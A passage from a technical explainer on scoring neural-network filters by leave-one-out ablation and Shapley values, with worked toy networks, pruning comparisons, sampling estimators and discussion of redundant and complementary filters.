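With 25 images of a class, recall after a removal can take only 26 values, one for each number of correct answers from 0 to 25. If we score all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 this way, at least 663 must have the same score. Far more will tie in practice, because most single removals hardly affect accuracy, as Barrett and colleagues note, and a removal that changes no answers scores zero.

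The order among tied filters is arbitrary, and many sorting programs keep tied items in their input order, which for a network is usually layer by layer. A ranking may therefore seem to favor early layers only because of how the program ordered the ties.

Two filters can also tie when one matters more than the other. Suppose removing filter A makes the network fail on 1% of all zebra pictures, and removing filter B makes it fail on 4%. In a random sample of 25 pictures, A has a 78% chance of scoring zero and B has a 36% chance. With 1,000 pictures, A would cause about 10 errors and B about 40, and A would rarely score higher than B by chance.

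Using a loss instead of recall breaks the ties without more images. If removing a filter lowers the network's probability for "zebra" from 0.90 to 0.85, recall stays the same, but the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) rises from 0.105 to 0.163. The order may still be wrong, because 25 pictures are a small sample and a filter can change the network's confidence without changing its answers. More images help with both recall and loss.

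Scoring filters on 25 images would produce ties even in a network where every filter worked independently. Interaction between filters causes a separate problem, because a filter with a perfect substitute would not score higher even with a million images. Only this second problem requires measurements on sub-networks with other filters missing.

Measuring many sub-networks helps with both coarse resolution and interactions between filters, so the two problems are easy to confuse. Recall on 25 images moves in steps of 4 points, while the average of 100 such measurements moves in steps of 0.04, so the average separates filters that leave-one-out leaves tied, whether or not any filters interact. If a score based on such averages beats leave-one-out on the recall of a single class, part of the advantage may come from finer resolution. A fairer comparison would compute leave-one-out with a continuous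 loss or on more images.

### Filters that cover for each other or depend on each other

For two filters i and j, we can write the cost of removing both as

```
V(N) - V(N without i and j) = score of i + score of j + interaction
```

where the interaction is whatever the two leave-one-out scores fail to account for. If i and j are perfect substitutes, both score zero, and the interaction is the entire cost of losing them. If they are useful only together, each score already contains the entire cost. The sum then counts it twice, and the interaction is negative.

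Redundancy makes a ranking misleading at both ends. An engineer who deletes the lowest-ranked filters will delete both members of a redundant pair, and a researcher who studies the highest-ranked ones will miss both. Complementary filters cause a milder problem. They are important, but when filters are removed cumulatively from the top, the step that removes the second of the pair does no further damage.

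Some training methods encourage redundancy. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, and Morcos and colleagues argue that a network can withstand this by storing the same information in several units, with just enough copies to survive the fraction used in training. They trained perceptrons on handwritten digits with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%, some with the true labels and some with random labels, which a network can only memorise. All the perceptrons lost very little training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout fraction. Beyond that point, those trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. In a network with this kind of redundancy, nearly every leave-one-out score is close to zero, even though removing many units together would greatly reduce accuracy.

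### Measured interactions

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units one at a time and in pairs from a small perceptron that recognized handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. The perceptron had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. They removed a unit by setting its incoming weights to zero, which made its output zero because the network had no biases.

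In the first hidden layer, the effect of removing a single unit varied widely. Removing unit 12 reduced accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, mostly because the network could no longer recognise the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Accuracy fell by 25.4 points without unit 3, 14.6 without unit 20, 11.6 without unit 19 and only 1.4 without unit 6. Removing unit 3 also raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so even a very useful unit can have a negative score for one class.

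Removing some pairs of units did more damage than the sum of their single removals. Units 4 and 16 exceeded the sum by the most. More than half of the 6s became unrecognisable only when units 12 and 19 were both missing. Improvements from removing a pair can also exceed the sum. Removing unit 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points and removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16.

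Meyes and colleagues interpret the extra damage as redundancy, meaning that two units represent the same features. But the same pattern can appear in accuracy without any duplication. If the network correctly classifies an image as a 6, and two unrelated units each supply 60% of the winning margin, it will get the answer wrong only after losing both. The distinction hardly matters for a ranking, since leave-one-out underestimates the pair in either case.

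Leave-one-out must also overestimate the damage from removing some groups of units in this network. The scores of units 12, 3, 20 and 19 add up to 96.1 points, but the network's accuracy could fall by only 94.6 points, so removing all four together must lower accuracy by less than the sum of their scores. The paper gives three of the 190 possible pairs in this 20-unit layer as examples of the opposite error, where removing both units does more damage than the sum of their scores, but it does not report how common this is.

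Molchanov and colleagues found signs of interaction in a much larger convolutional network, the bird version of VGG-16. They removed its filters one after another in two orders based on the oracle's scores, without retraining the network or updating the scores. One order started with the filters whose individual removal reduced the loss most, and the other with those whose removal changed the loss least in either direction. If the effects simply added up, the first order would have produced the lower loss at every step, but the second kept training accuracy higher. Molchanov and colleagues conclude that large individual changes create an instability that accumulates, even when each change is an improvement by itself. They plotted accuracy and not loss, so a mismatch between the two could explain part of the result.

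Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, show how redundant a layer can be. One of their perceptrons, trained on CIFAR-10, had 500 neurons in its fourth hidden layer. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative ones before the network could no longer classify, yet 100 of these were enough for full performance. By contrast, the third hidden layer had about 70 active neurons, and the network needed these but none of the others. Removing one neuron at a time could easily give low scores to useful neurons in the fourth layer, because many others can do the same work.

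### Class-selective units

Studies of class-selective units, which respond much more to one class than to the others, show that it is difficult to draw conclusions from single removals. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity by taking a unit's average response to the class it responds to most and its average response to all other classes, then dividing their difference by their sum. The result is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

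They then removed units one at a time and measured the change in loss on test images. Selectivity predicted the damage poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.095 in a perceptron for handwritten digits and -0.428 in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where the negative relationship came mostly from the early layers. Ties cannot explain these results, because the loss was continuous.

Amjad and colleagues suspected that single removals were too weak a test, because networks have many spare neurons. They instead removed neurons cumulatively, ranking them by selectivity and by mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the class from a neuron's output. When they ranked all the neurons in a single list, their results still agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. In a digit network trained with dropout, removing the least informative neurons first harmed the network much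 more than removing neurons at random.

When they ranked each layer of the ReLU networks separately, removing a layer's most informative neurons generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing the least informative did less. The single list had failed because second-layer neurons were individually more informative than first-layer ones, but also more redundant. Starting from the bottom of the list therefore removed almost the entire first layer, on which the second depends. Amjad and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, where a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

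Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe the disagreement as one between single and cumulative removal, and attribute it to redundancy. This explains only part of the disagreement, because cumulative removal did not change the result until Amjad and colleagues also analysed each layer separately. Morcos and colleagues had also analysed layers separately, but still found no positive relationship in their convolutional networks. The remaining difference may be due to cumulative removal or to the type of network. The convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues got less clear results when they added it to their own networks.

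Mutual information can also miss important neurons, including some that leave-one-out detects. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two neurons that are each on or off, where the class depends only on whether their states differ. Neither neuron alone reveals anything about the class, so each has zero mutual information with it. Removing either one makes the class unpredictable, so leave-one-out would rank both highly.

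Leavitt and Morcos raise a further objection to all scores based on removal. Removing a unit shows how much a trained network depends on it, but the rest of the network was trained with that unit present, so the result cannot show whether the network needed to learn that kind of unit at all. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes that nearly all studies of whether selectivity matters relied on single removals. Leavitt and Morcos instead added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss. They found that the networks needed very little selectivity and that reducing it sometimes improved performance.

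A high leave-one-out score shows that the network relies on a filter now, but the network may still be able to learn to do without it. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters in each of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, one layer at a time. After retraining for a single pass through the training images, the network was within one percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the right label is among its five best guesses).

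### From single filters to groups

Removing filters in groups as well as alone can account for interactions between them. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) treats leave-one-out as the simplest case of this method, in which each filter is removed while all the others are present. The paper extends it to pairs, triples and larger groups.

The 4,224 filters of VGG-16 form about 8.9 million pairs and 12.6 billion triples. Testing only single filters and pairs can miss important filters, because if any one of three filters can replace the other two, removing any two of them does not reduce performance. A complete search would need to evaluate 2^4224 sub-networks, a number with 1,272 digits, so any practical method can evaluate only a small sample of them.

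## Scoring a filter by its average effect across many sub-networks: the Shapley value

Leave-one-out measures a filter's effect only when every other filter is present. The Shapley value averages the filter's effect over every sub-network it could be added to. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members when what each member adds depends on who else is there. Here the filters correspond to the members, and V corresponds to the group's earnings.

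### The formula

If a sub-network S lacks filter i, adding i changes performance by V(S with i) - V(S). This is the filter's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value of i, written φ(i), is a weighted sum of these contributions:

```
φ(i) = sum over all S without i of

       |S|! × (n - |S| - 1)!
       ---------------------  ×  [V(S with i) - V(S)]
                n!
```

Here n is the number of filters in N, |S| is the number of filters in S, and the exclamation mark is the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1). The sum covers every subset S of the other n - 1 filters, including the empty set. Ancona and colleagues and Adamczewski and colleagues define N as the filters in one layer and leave the rest of the network intact. Ghorbani and Zou define N as every filter in the network.

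The weights come from counting orders. Suppose we start with no filters and add all n of them one at a time. There are n! possible orders, and in |S|! × (n - |S| - 1)! of them the filters of S come before i and all the others come after it. The formula is therefore the same as

```
φ(i) = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of

       [V(filters before i, plus i) - V(filters before i)]
```

In a random order, filter i is equally likely to land in any position, so the number of filters before it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n - 1. We can therefore compute the Shapley value in a third way, by averaging the filter's marginal contributions over all sub-networks of each size, then averaging the n results with equal weight. Only one sub-network contains all n - 1 other filters, and filter i's contribution to it is the leave-one-out score, so that score is one term of the Shapley value,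 with weight 1/n. This weight is 1/3 in a layer of three filters and 1/17,216 in Inception-v3.

### A layer with three filters

Adamczewski and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a layer of three filters. Accuracy is 90% with the layer intact and 10% with all three filters removed.

| Filters kept | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 65% | 80% | 85% | 90% |

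Filter 1 comes first in two of the six orders, where it raises accuracy by 45 points, from 10% to 55%. It adds 15 points if only filter 2 is already present and 35 if only filter 3 is. It adds 5 points in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is (45 + 45 + 15 + 35 + 5 + 5)/6 = 25 points. The next table gives the results for all three filters, averaged by the number of filters already present.

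| | None present | One present | Both present (leave-one-out) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 45 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Filter 2 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Filter 3 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 40 | 80 |

The paper gives 30.3 for filter 3, but this must be an error because the three Shapley values have to add up to 90 - 10 = 80. Filter 1 is the most useful by itself but the least useful alongside the other two, and leave-one-out ranks all three filters in the opposite order from their performance alone.

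The reason is that the filters' contributions overlap. Filters 1 and 2 add 45 and 40 points alone but only 55 together, an overlap of 30. Filters 1 and 3 overlap by 10, and filters 2 and 3 don't overlap. Leave-one-out subtracts each overlap in full from both filters, which leaves filter 1 with 45 - 30 - 10 = 5. The Shapley value splits each overlap equally between the two filters, which leaves filter 1 with 45 - 15 - 5 = 25.

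Splitting the overlap fairly does not guarantee a good order of removal. Filters 1 and 2 rank lowest under both Shapley values and leave-one-out, but deleting them leaves an accuracy of 45%, the worst result for any pair. Deleting 2 and 3 would leave 55%. No ranking could give the best choice for both one and two deletions here, because the best single filter to delete is filter 1, which is not in the best pair. Adamczewski and colleagues make the general point that the best sets of different sizes need not contain one another, so a fixed order cannot always match them.

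### The properties that single out the Shapley value

Four properties together define the Shapley value, and no other score has all of them.

- Null player: a filter that never changes V, whichever filters are present, scores zero. A filter whose weights are all zero is an example.
- Symmetry: two filters get the same score if swapping one for the other never changes V.
- Additivity: if V is the sum of two metrics, a filter's score for V is the sum of its scores for each. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that may not share patient data. Each can score the filters on its own patients, and the scores can then be added up.
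- Efficiency: the scores of all filters add up to V(N) - V(empty), the performance of the full network minus that of the network with every filter in N removed.

Efficiency holds for the average because it holds for each order. In the order 1, 2, 3, accuracy rises from 10% to 55%, 65% and 90%, and the steps of 45, 10 and 25 points add up to the total rise of 80. Efficiency also holds when adding a filter lowers accuracy, because the drop counts as a negative step and the total stays the same. *Neuron ranking* (Adamczewski and Park, 2019), an earlier paper on Shapley values for filters, suggests that it may fail in that case. Ghorbani and Zou give the total as V(N), without subtracting V(empty). This makes little difference for a network with 1,000 classes, which gets 0.1% right by guessing, but a large difference for one that chooses between two genders.

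The three-filter example also shows why no other score has all four properties. We can write its accuracy as a constant 10 points plus terms that apply only when certain filters are present: 45 for filter 1, 40 for filter 2, 35 for filter 3, -30 for filters 1 and 2 together, and -10 for filters 1 and 3 together. Any V can be written as a sum of this kind, with each term belonging to a group of filters. The null-player property gives filters outside the group none of its term, symmetry gives those in the group equal shares, and efficiency requires the shares to add up to the full term. By additivity, each filter's score is the sum of its shares, which gives 25, 25 and 30 for filters 1, 2 and 3.

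Leave-one-out also has the first three properties but not efficiency, since its scores add up to 40 here instead of 80. A plain average that gives every sub-network the same weight lacks efficiency too. Efficiency fixes the sum of the scores, which is essential for dividing credit, but a ranking depends only on their order. This weakens the argument from uniqueness, so the case for ranking filters by Shapley value has to rest mainly on how well the ranking works.

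### Earlier use on lesioned networks

Neuroscientists used the Shapley value on networks well before anyone used it on image classifiers. They had long studied the function of brain areas by damaging one at a time, but *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) questioned whether single lesions were adequate even for simple systems. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) then introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes the value from experiments that damage several parts at once. The paper applied it to a model of the neurons that control swimming in the lamprey, and to experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

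Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, extended the method to genes and to living worms. They explain that single perturbations often have little effect because genes have duplicates and overlapping functions. For eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, the full calculation needs results for 2^8 = 256 combinations of lesions, but experimenters had tested only 31, so a statistical model estimated the rest. In an artificial network, a program can measure V for any combination of filters, so no such estimates are needed. Dixit and colleagues use the same method for the perceptrons described earlier.

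### Estimating the value from random orders

Computing the exact Shapley value is impractical for most layers. Adamczewski and colleagues state that a layer of 64 filters would require 10^89 operations, which is the number of possible orders of the filters. Because many orders share the same sub-networks, the number of sub-networks to evaluate is smaller, but it is still 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 to 20 filters.

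The usual solution is to sample random orders of the filters. For each order, a program removes the filters one by one and records how much V drops at each step. Removing filters in one order gives the same marginal contributions as adding them in the reverse order, so one pass from the full network to the empty one yields one contribution for every filter. The average of a filter's contributions over many random orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

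A ranking needs more orders when the filters' contributions vary more from one order to another. In the three-filter example, filter 1's contributions range from 5 to 45. Its true value is 5 points lower than filter 3's, but averaging over only five random orders would place it above filter 3 in 25% of cases and tie them in another 11%. Adamczewski and colleagues used 5 to 10 orders per layer. Dixit and colleagues used 1,000 orders to score 256 components of a large language model.

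Shapley values can also be estimated by regression. Adamczewski and colleagues sample sub-networks, measure V for each, and fit one number per filter so that the sum for the filters present is as close as possible to the sub-network's performance. With weights that favour nearly empty and nearly complete sub-networks, the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values. Adamczewski and colleagues report that this method converges as fast as averaging over orders but can be numerically unstable. Because Shapley values are added together in this fit, they describe a network as if its filters acted independently. Interactions affect the values, but as Dixit and colleagues note, the values cannot be used to tell which filters depend on each other or overlap.

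### Truncation and bandit sampling

Ghorbani and Zou needed to score 17,216 filters at once, so they added two shortcuts to random sampling. Their program works as follows.

1. Put all the filters in a random order, pick a batch of images (128 for overall accuracy on Inception-v3) and measure V for the intact network.
2. Remove the filters in that order and record the drop in V at each step.
3. As soon as V falls below a threshold, treat the network as dead. Stop measuring and record a drop of zero for every filter still to come.
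4. Update each filter's average drop, along with a confidence interval that probably contains its true value.
5. Find the k-th largest average, where k is the number of top filters wanted (100 in their experiments). In the next round, take new measurements only for filters whose interval extends past that number on both sides by more than a small tolerance.
6. Repeat with a new order until no such filters remain.

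Step 3, the truncation, reduces computation nearly tenfold because most of the filters in each order come after the network's performance has collapsed.

Steps 4 to 6 treat the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to keep trying. A filter whose interval lies entirely above the k-th largest value is almost certainly in the top k, and one whose interval lies entirely below it is almost certainly not. Measuring either filter again would be a waste, so the program concentrates on the filters near that value.

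Ghorbani and Zou tested the bandit step against plain Monte Carlo sampling, which measures every filter until its estimate is precise enough. They used SqueezeNet, the network of 2,976 filters that they had trained to recognise gender. The bandit version needed only 8.7% as many samples on average, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the Monte Carlo scores, so stopping early on some filters barely changed the ranking.

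The precision of the Inception-v3 scores is less clear. With the paper's settings, each confidence interval after t samples extends at least 7/(t - 1) on either side of the average, on a scale where 1 is 100% accuracy. The k-th filter's interval always contains its own average, so the filter stays in the sampling set until the interval is as narrow as the tolerance of 0.0001, which takes about 70,000 samples. The paper reports only 3,000 orders for Inception-v3, although a figure of about 30,000 can be calculated from its total number of network evaluations. In either case, the run must have ended before the published stopping rule took effect.

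After 3,000 samples the interval extends at least 0.23 percentage points each way. The intact network is 74% accurate, so the average filter's value is only about 74/17,216 = 0.004 points. Ghorbani and Zou note that such intervals are pessimistic, and the agreement on SqueezeNet supports this. The program is also designed to find the top 100 filters, whose values are much larger than average. The order of the thousands of filters further down is less certain, which matters for compression but not for choosing filters to study.

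### What the truncated estimate measures

In Inception-v3, nearly all of a filter's Shapley value comes from large sub-networks, although the formula covers every size. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the network's filters in 100 random orders, it stopped working after losing about 10% of them. In the scoring runs, most orders reached the threshold before 1,500 removals, or 9% of the filters. A given filter is among the first 1,500 in about one order in eleven, and it scores zero in the other ten. Its estimated value is therefore about one-eleventh of the average drop it causes when removed from a network already missing 0% to 9% of its filters.

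Truncation is not the main reason for this, because the exact Shapley value would also get little from heavily damaged networks. Removing another filter from a network that already performs at chance level changes almost nothing. Truncation discards the last part of the decline, between the threshold and chance. The paper gives the threshold for Inception-v3 as 20% in one appendix and 10% in another. With an intact accuracy of 74%, the estimates would add up to at least 54 points with the 20% threshold and at least 64 with the 10% threshold, instead of almost 74. For SqueezeNet the threshold is 60%, because a network that always predicts the more common gender is right on 60% of the test faces.

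The early collapse makes the Shapley value less sensitive to redundancy. Consider two filters that are perfect substitutes, so that removing either one alone leaves accuracy unchanged and removing both lowers it by 2 points. Without a collapse, each filter would be removed after its partner in half of all orders, so its Shapley value would be 1 point. If the network instead collapses once a tenth of its filters are gone, each filter gets credit only when both are in the first tenth of the order and its partner is removed first. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1/2 = 0.5%, so its Shapley value falls to 0.01 points.

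Two complementary filters get much higher values. If removing either one loses the same 2 points, a filter is credited with that loss whenever it is among the first tenth removed and is removed before its partner. The chance of this is 9.5%, so its value is 0.19 points, 19 times that of a redundant filter.

| Value of each filter, in points | Redundant pair | Complementary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 2 |
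| Shapley, no collapse | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley, collapse after 10% | 0.01 | 0.19 |

So in a network that collapses early, the Shapley value treats redundant filters much more like leave-one-out does than the formula suggests. Larger groups of substitutes score even lower, because the whole group would have to fall in the first tenth. The calculation simplifies by assuming that the pair's effect stays the same until the collapse.

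The estimate can also differ from leave-one-out because many correct answers win by a smaller margin when several hundred filters are missing. Removing one more filter may then change a few answers, even if removing it from the intact network changed none. This is also an interaction, but it is between the filter and the general damage to the network, and it doesn't require the filter to have any particular substitute.

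### Negative values and averages over images

A filter has a negative Shapley value if adding it lowers V on average. Kaufman and colleagues found that one pair of worm neurons, ASH, had a negative value for finding attractive chemicals. This fits other experiments in which the same neurons helped the worm avoid toxic chemicals.

Negative values made it possible to repair the gender network. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative values, average accuracy on the balanced set of faces rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. They measured these accuracies on faces they had not used for scoring. Accuracy on the original type of photograph fell only slightly.

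Ancona and colleagues ran a more extreme test of the sign. They took networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 units each and random weights, and removed every unit with a negative value without training the weights. The best of five networks went from about 10% accuracy, which is chance, to 50.01% on handwritten digits and 23.25% on CIFAR-10. Choosing the units is a kind of training, since the values come from labelled training images, but the experiment shows that the sign helps identify harmful units.

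Removing many filters with low or negative values at once isn't necessarily safe, because each value is an average over sub-networks, not a prediction for a particular one. Dixit and colleagues scored the components of their language model on arithmetic and then tested the model on school mathematics problems. Removing the lowest-ranked component raised accuracy slightly, but removing the lowest five reduced it by about 4%.

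Averaging over images can also hide what a filter does. Overall accuracy is an average over images, so by additivity a filter's Shapley value is the average of its values for each image. As with leave-one-out, a filter that helps on half the images and does equal harm on the other half scores zero. Dixit and colleagues found neurons that made some digits easier to recognise and others harder in their digit-recognition networks trained without regularisation. Ancona and colleagues found units with large positive values on some images and large negative values on others, and argue that a plain average leads engineers to delete units that a substantial share of the images depend on.

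They therefore rank each unit by the mean of its values across images plus twice their standard deviation. In the made-up example below, a positive value means that the unit reduces the loss.

| | Half the images | Other half | Mean | Mean + 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | +1.0 | -1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Unit B | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unit C | -0.1 | -0.1 | -0.1 | -0.1 |

The mean ranks A below B, but the adjusted score ranks A far above B. Unit C, which does a little harm on every image, still ranks last and is removed first. Ancona and colleagues report that this ranking gave significantly better results than the plain mean. This agrees with Molchanov and colleagues, who found that accuracy holds up better when filters with large effects are kept, even if removing them would lower the loss.

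However, the adjustment can keep a unit that does harm on average. For example, a unit with a mean of -0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a score of 0.7 and is kept. The adjusted score also lacks additivity and efficiency, so the argument that only the Shapley value has all four properties no longer applies to it. Ancona and colleagues use this score in their pruning experiments on trained networks, so their results are evidence for ranking by the adjusted score, not by the Shapley value itself.

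## Six filters ranked by all four methods

An invented network with six filters, A to F, is small enough for us to calculate every score and every removal exactly. It shows what can happen with each ranking, but not how often it happens in real networks, because the numbers are arbitrary. The network's accuracy in percent is

```
V(S) = 10
     + 40 if S contains A or B (or both)
     + 16 if S contains C
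     + 24 if S contains both E and F
```

Accuracy is 90% with all six filters and 10% with none. A and B are redundant, E and F are complementary, C works independently of the others, and D does nothing.

Two identical filters behave like A and B only if half their combined signal is enough for the right answer, which the example assumes. The next layer adds their responses together, so removing one filter halves the signal. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that adjusting the outgoing weights lets either neuron in such a pair replace the other, but removing a filter leaves those weights unchanged.

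### Calculating the scores

The two norms do not depend on V, so we can choose their values freely. We give D the largest weights and the second-largest response, although later layers do not use it.

Filters A and B both have a leave-one-out score of zero, because if we remove either one, the other still supplies the 40 points. Removing C loses 16 points. Removing either E or F loses 24, because each is useless without the other.

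A filter's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds over every possible order of adding the filters. A adds 40 points if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after. A comes before B in half of all orders, so its value is 20, and the same is true of B. E adds 24 points only if F is already present, and F adds 24 only if E is, so each has a value of 12. C adds 16 in every order, and D adds nothing.

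| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | |
| Response norm | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 64 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 80 |

As in the three-filter layer, the last two rows differ because the Shapley value splits what a group adds jointly equally among its members, while leave-one-out gives each member the full amount. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) calls this joint amount the group's Harsanyi dividend. A and B have dividends of 40 each and -40 as a pair, so A gets 40 - 20 = 20 from the Shapley value and 40 - 40 = 0 from leave-one-out. E and F have dividends of zero alone and 24 as a pair.

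Leave-one-out thus counts the 24 points of the complementary pair twice, and the error grows with the size of the group. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) shows that when a payoff requires every member of a group, each member's Shapley value is an equal share of that payoff. If the 24 points required ten filters instead of two, each filter would have a Shapley value of 2.4 and a leave-one-out score of 24.

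Leave-one-out also gives A and B the same score as the useless filter D. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) consider this a defect when it happens to two interchangeable representations in a language model, because both are important. But *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* proposes giving little importance to neurons that contain only redundant information.

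The right view depends on how the ranking will be used. Filter A is safe to delete by itself, but A and B together supply half of the network's 80 points above the 10% baseline.

### Removing the highest-ranked filters

The next table shows the accuracy after removing the top one, two, three and four filters, where lower is better. The random row is the average over all sets of that size, and the last row is the lowest accuracy that removing any set of that size can produce.

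| Ranking | Order of removal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | D, C, E, F | 90 | 74 | 50 | 50 |
| Response norm | C, D, A, E | 74 | 74 | 74 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out | E, F, C, then A, B or D | 66 | 66 | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value | A, B, C, E | 90 | 50 | 34 | 10 |
| Random | | 79.3 | 67.6 | 54.8 | 40.9 |
| Lowest possible | | 66 | 50 | 26 | 10 |

Leave-one-out necessarily gives the best result for one removal. Its second removal is F, which has no effect once E is gone, and F's score would fall to zero if we measured it again at that point. The fourth removal is A, B or D, and removing any of these changes nothing while A or B remains. After four removals, leave-one-out has done less damage than removing four filters at random.

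The Shapley ranking starts worse than random because removing A alone does not reduce the network's performance. It overtakes leave-one-out at the second removal, when B is gone too, and stays ahead. Comparing the two rankings after one removal therefore gives the opposite result from comparing them after four.

Shapley values do not identify the most damaging set of three either. Removing A, B and C, which have the highest values, leaves 34%, while removing A, B and E leaves 26%. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) explains the same problem in choosing training examples. Taking the items with the highest values maximises the sum of their scores, which is only a proxy for the performance of the set. Here the values of A, B and C sum to 56, and removing all three lowers the result by exactly 56 points. The values of A, B and E sum to only 52, but removing them lowers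 it by 64 because the loss of E also makes F useless.

As in the three-filter layer, no fixed order is best at every step. Such an order would have to remove E or F first and C second, but the most damaging set of three does not include C.

A Shapley value can be zero for a filter whose removal does serious harm. As an example of an interaction that the formula takes into account, Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help when both are present or both are absent, and do harm when only one is present. Suppose that accuracy is 90% with both or neither and 70% with just one. The neuron added first lowers accuracy by 20 points, and the one added second raises it by 20. Each is first in half of the orders, so both have a Shapley value of zero. Leave-one-out gives each a score of 20, which is the accuracy lost by removing one of them, although removing both leaves accuracy unchanged.

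### More than two substitutes

The Shapley ranking's advantage also depends on how many substitutes there are. Suppose we add a filter G that, like A and B, can supply the 40 points by itself. The Shapley values of A and B then fall to 40/3 = 13.3, and G has the same value. This is below C's 16 but still above the 12 of E and F. The leave-one-out scores of the original six filters do not change, and G scores zero.

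| Ranking | Order of removal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | E, F, C, then A, B, D or G | 66 | 66 | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value | C, A, B, G | 74 | 74 | 74 | 34 |

Removing filters in leave-one-out order now does more damage over the first three removals, because two of the first three filters removed in Shapley order still have a substitute at that point. With a fourth substitute, each filter in the group would have a Shapley value of 10 and rank below E and F, although the group as a whole would still have a higher value than any other part of the network.

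An experiment by Ghorbani and Zou is consistent with this dilution. They trained a second version of their gender-recognition network with 50% dropout. Its accuracy was 95.0%, against 98.0% for the original, and its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero. Removing its highest-ranked filters also reduced its performance less, which they attribute to greater redundancy. But removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance, so dropout had not given every important filter a substitute.

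### Deleting the lowest-ranked filters

An engineer compressing the original six-filter network deletes from the bottom of the ranking instead, with the following results.

| Ranking | Order of deletion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | B, A, F, E | 90 | 50 | 26 | 26 |
| Response norm | B, F, E, A | 90 | 66 | 66 | 26 |
| Leave-one-out | A, B and D in any order, then C | 90 | 50 or 90 | 50 | 34 |
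| Shapley value | D, E, F, C | 90 | 66 | 66 | 50 |
| Random | | 79.3 | 67.6 | 54.8 | 40.9 |
| Highest possible | | 90 | 90 | 74 | 66 |

The best pair to delete is D with either A or B, which does not reduce performance. Leave-one-out deletes such a pair in two of the three possible cases, depending on how the program orders the tied filters, but then deletes the other substitute as well. The Shapley ranking avoids that mistake by keeping both A and B to the end, but only one of them is needed, and it deletes E instead. With two deletions, it does slightly worse than the random average.

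*MinShap* (2026) describes the same weakness in ranking a model's inputs by Shapley value. An input that adds no information when all the others are known can still have a positive value, because it helps when some of the others are missing, so the ranking does not always identify the best subset. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reports that keeping the training examples with the highest values can work no better than choosing at random. Both results concern choosing a set from individual scores, though neither measures how often the problem occurs with filters.

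An unequal division would suit this engineer better. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a family of scores that divide the dividends in other proportions and still add up to the correct total. If the entire dividend of -40 goes to B, A scores 40 and B scores zero. Deleting the filters in the order D, B, E, F then leaves 90%, 90%, 66% and 66%, which is as good as possible except at three deletions. However, this division is not symmetric, since two interchangeable filters now have very different scores. Someone also has to discover that they are interchangeable before deciding which to keep.

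### A network in which the rankings agree

Interactions do not always change the order of the filters. The small network that Ancona and colleagues use to criticise the weight norm and APoZ computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 10. It has four units, which they also label A to D:

```
max(x1, x2) = 0.5 × ReLU(x2 - x1)     unit A
            + 0.5 × ReLU(x1 - x2)     unit B
            + 0.5 × ReLU(x1 + x2)     unit C
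            + 0   × response of D     unit D
```

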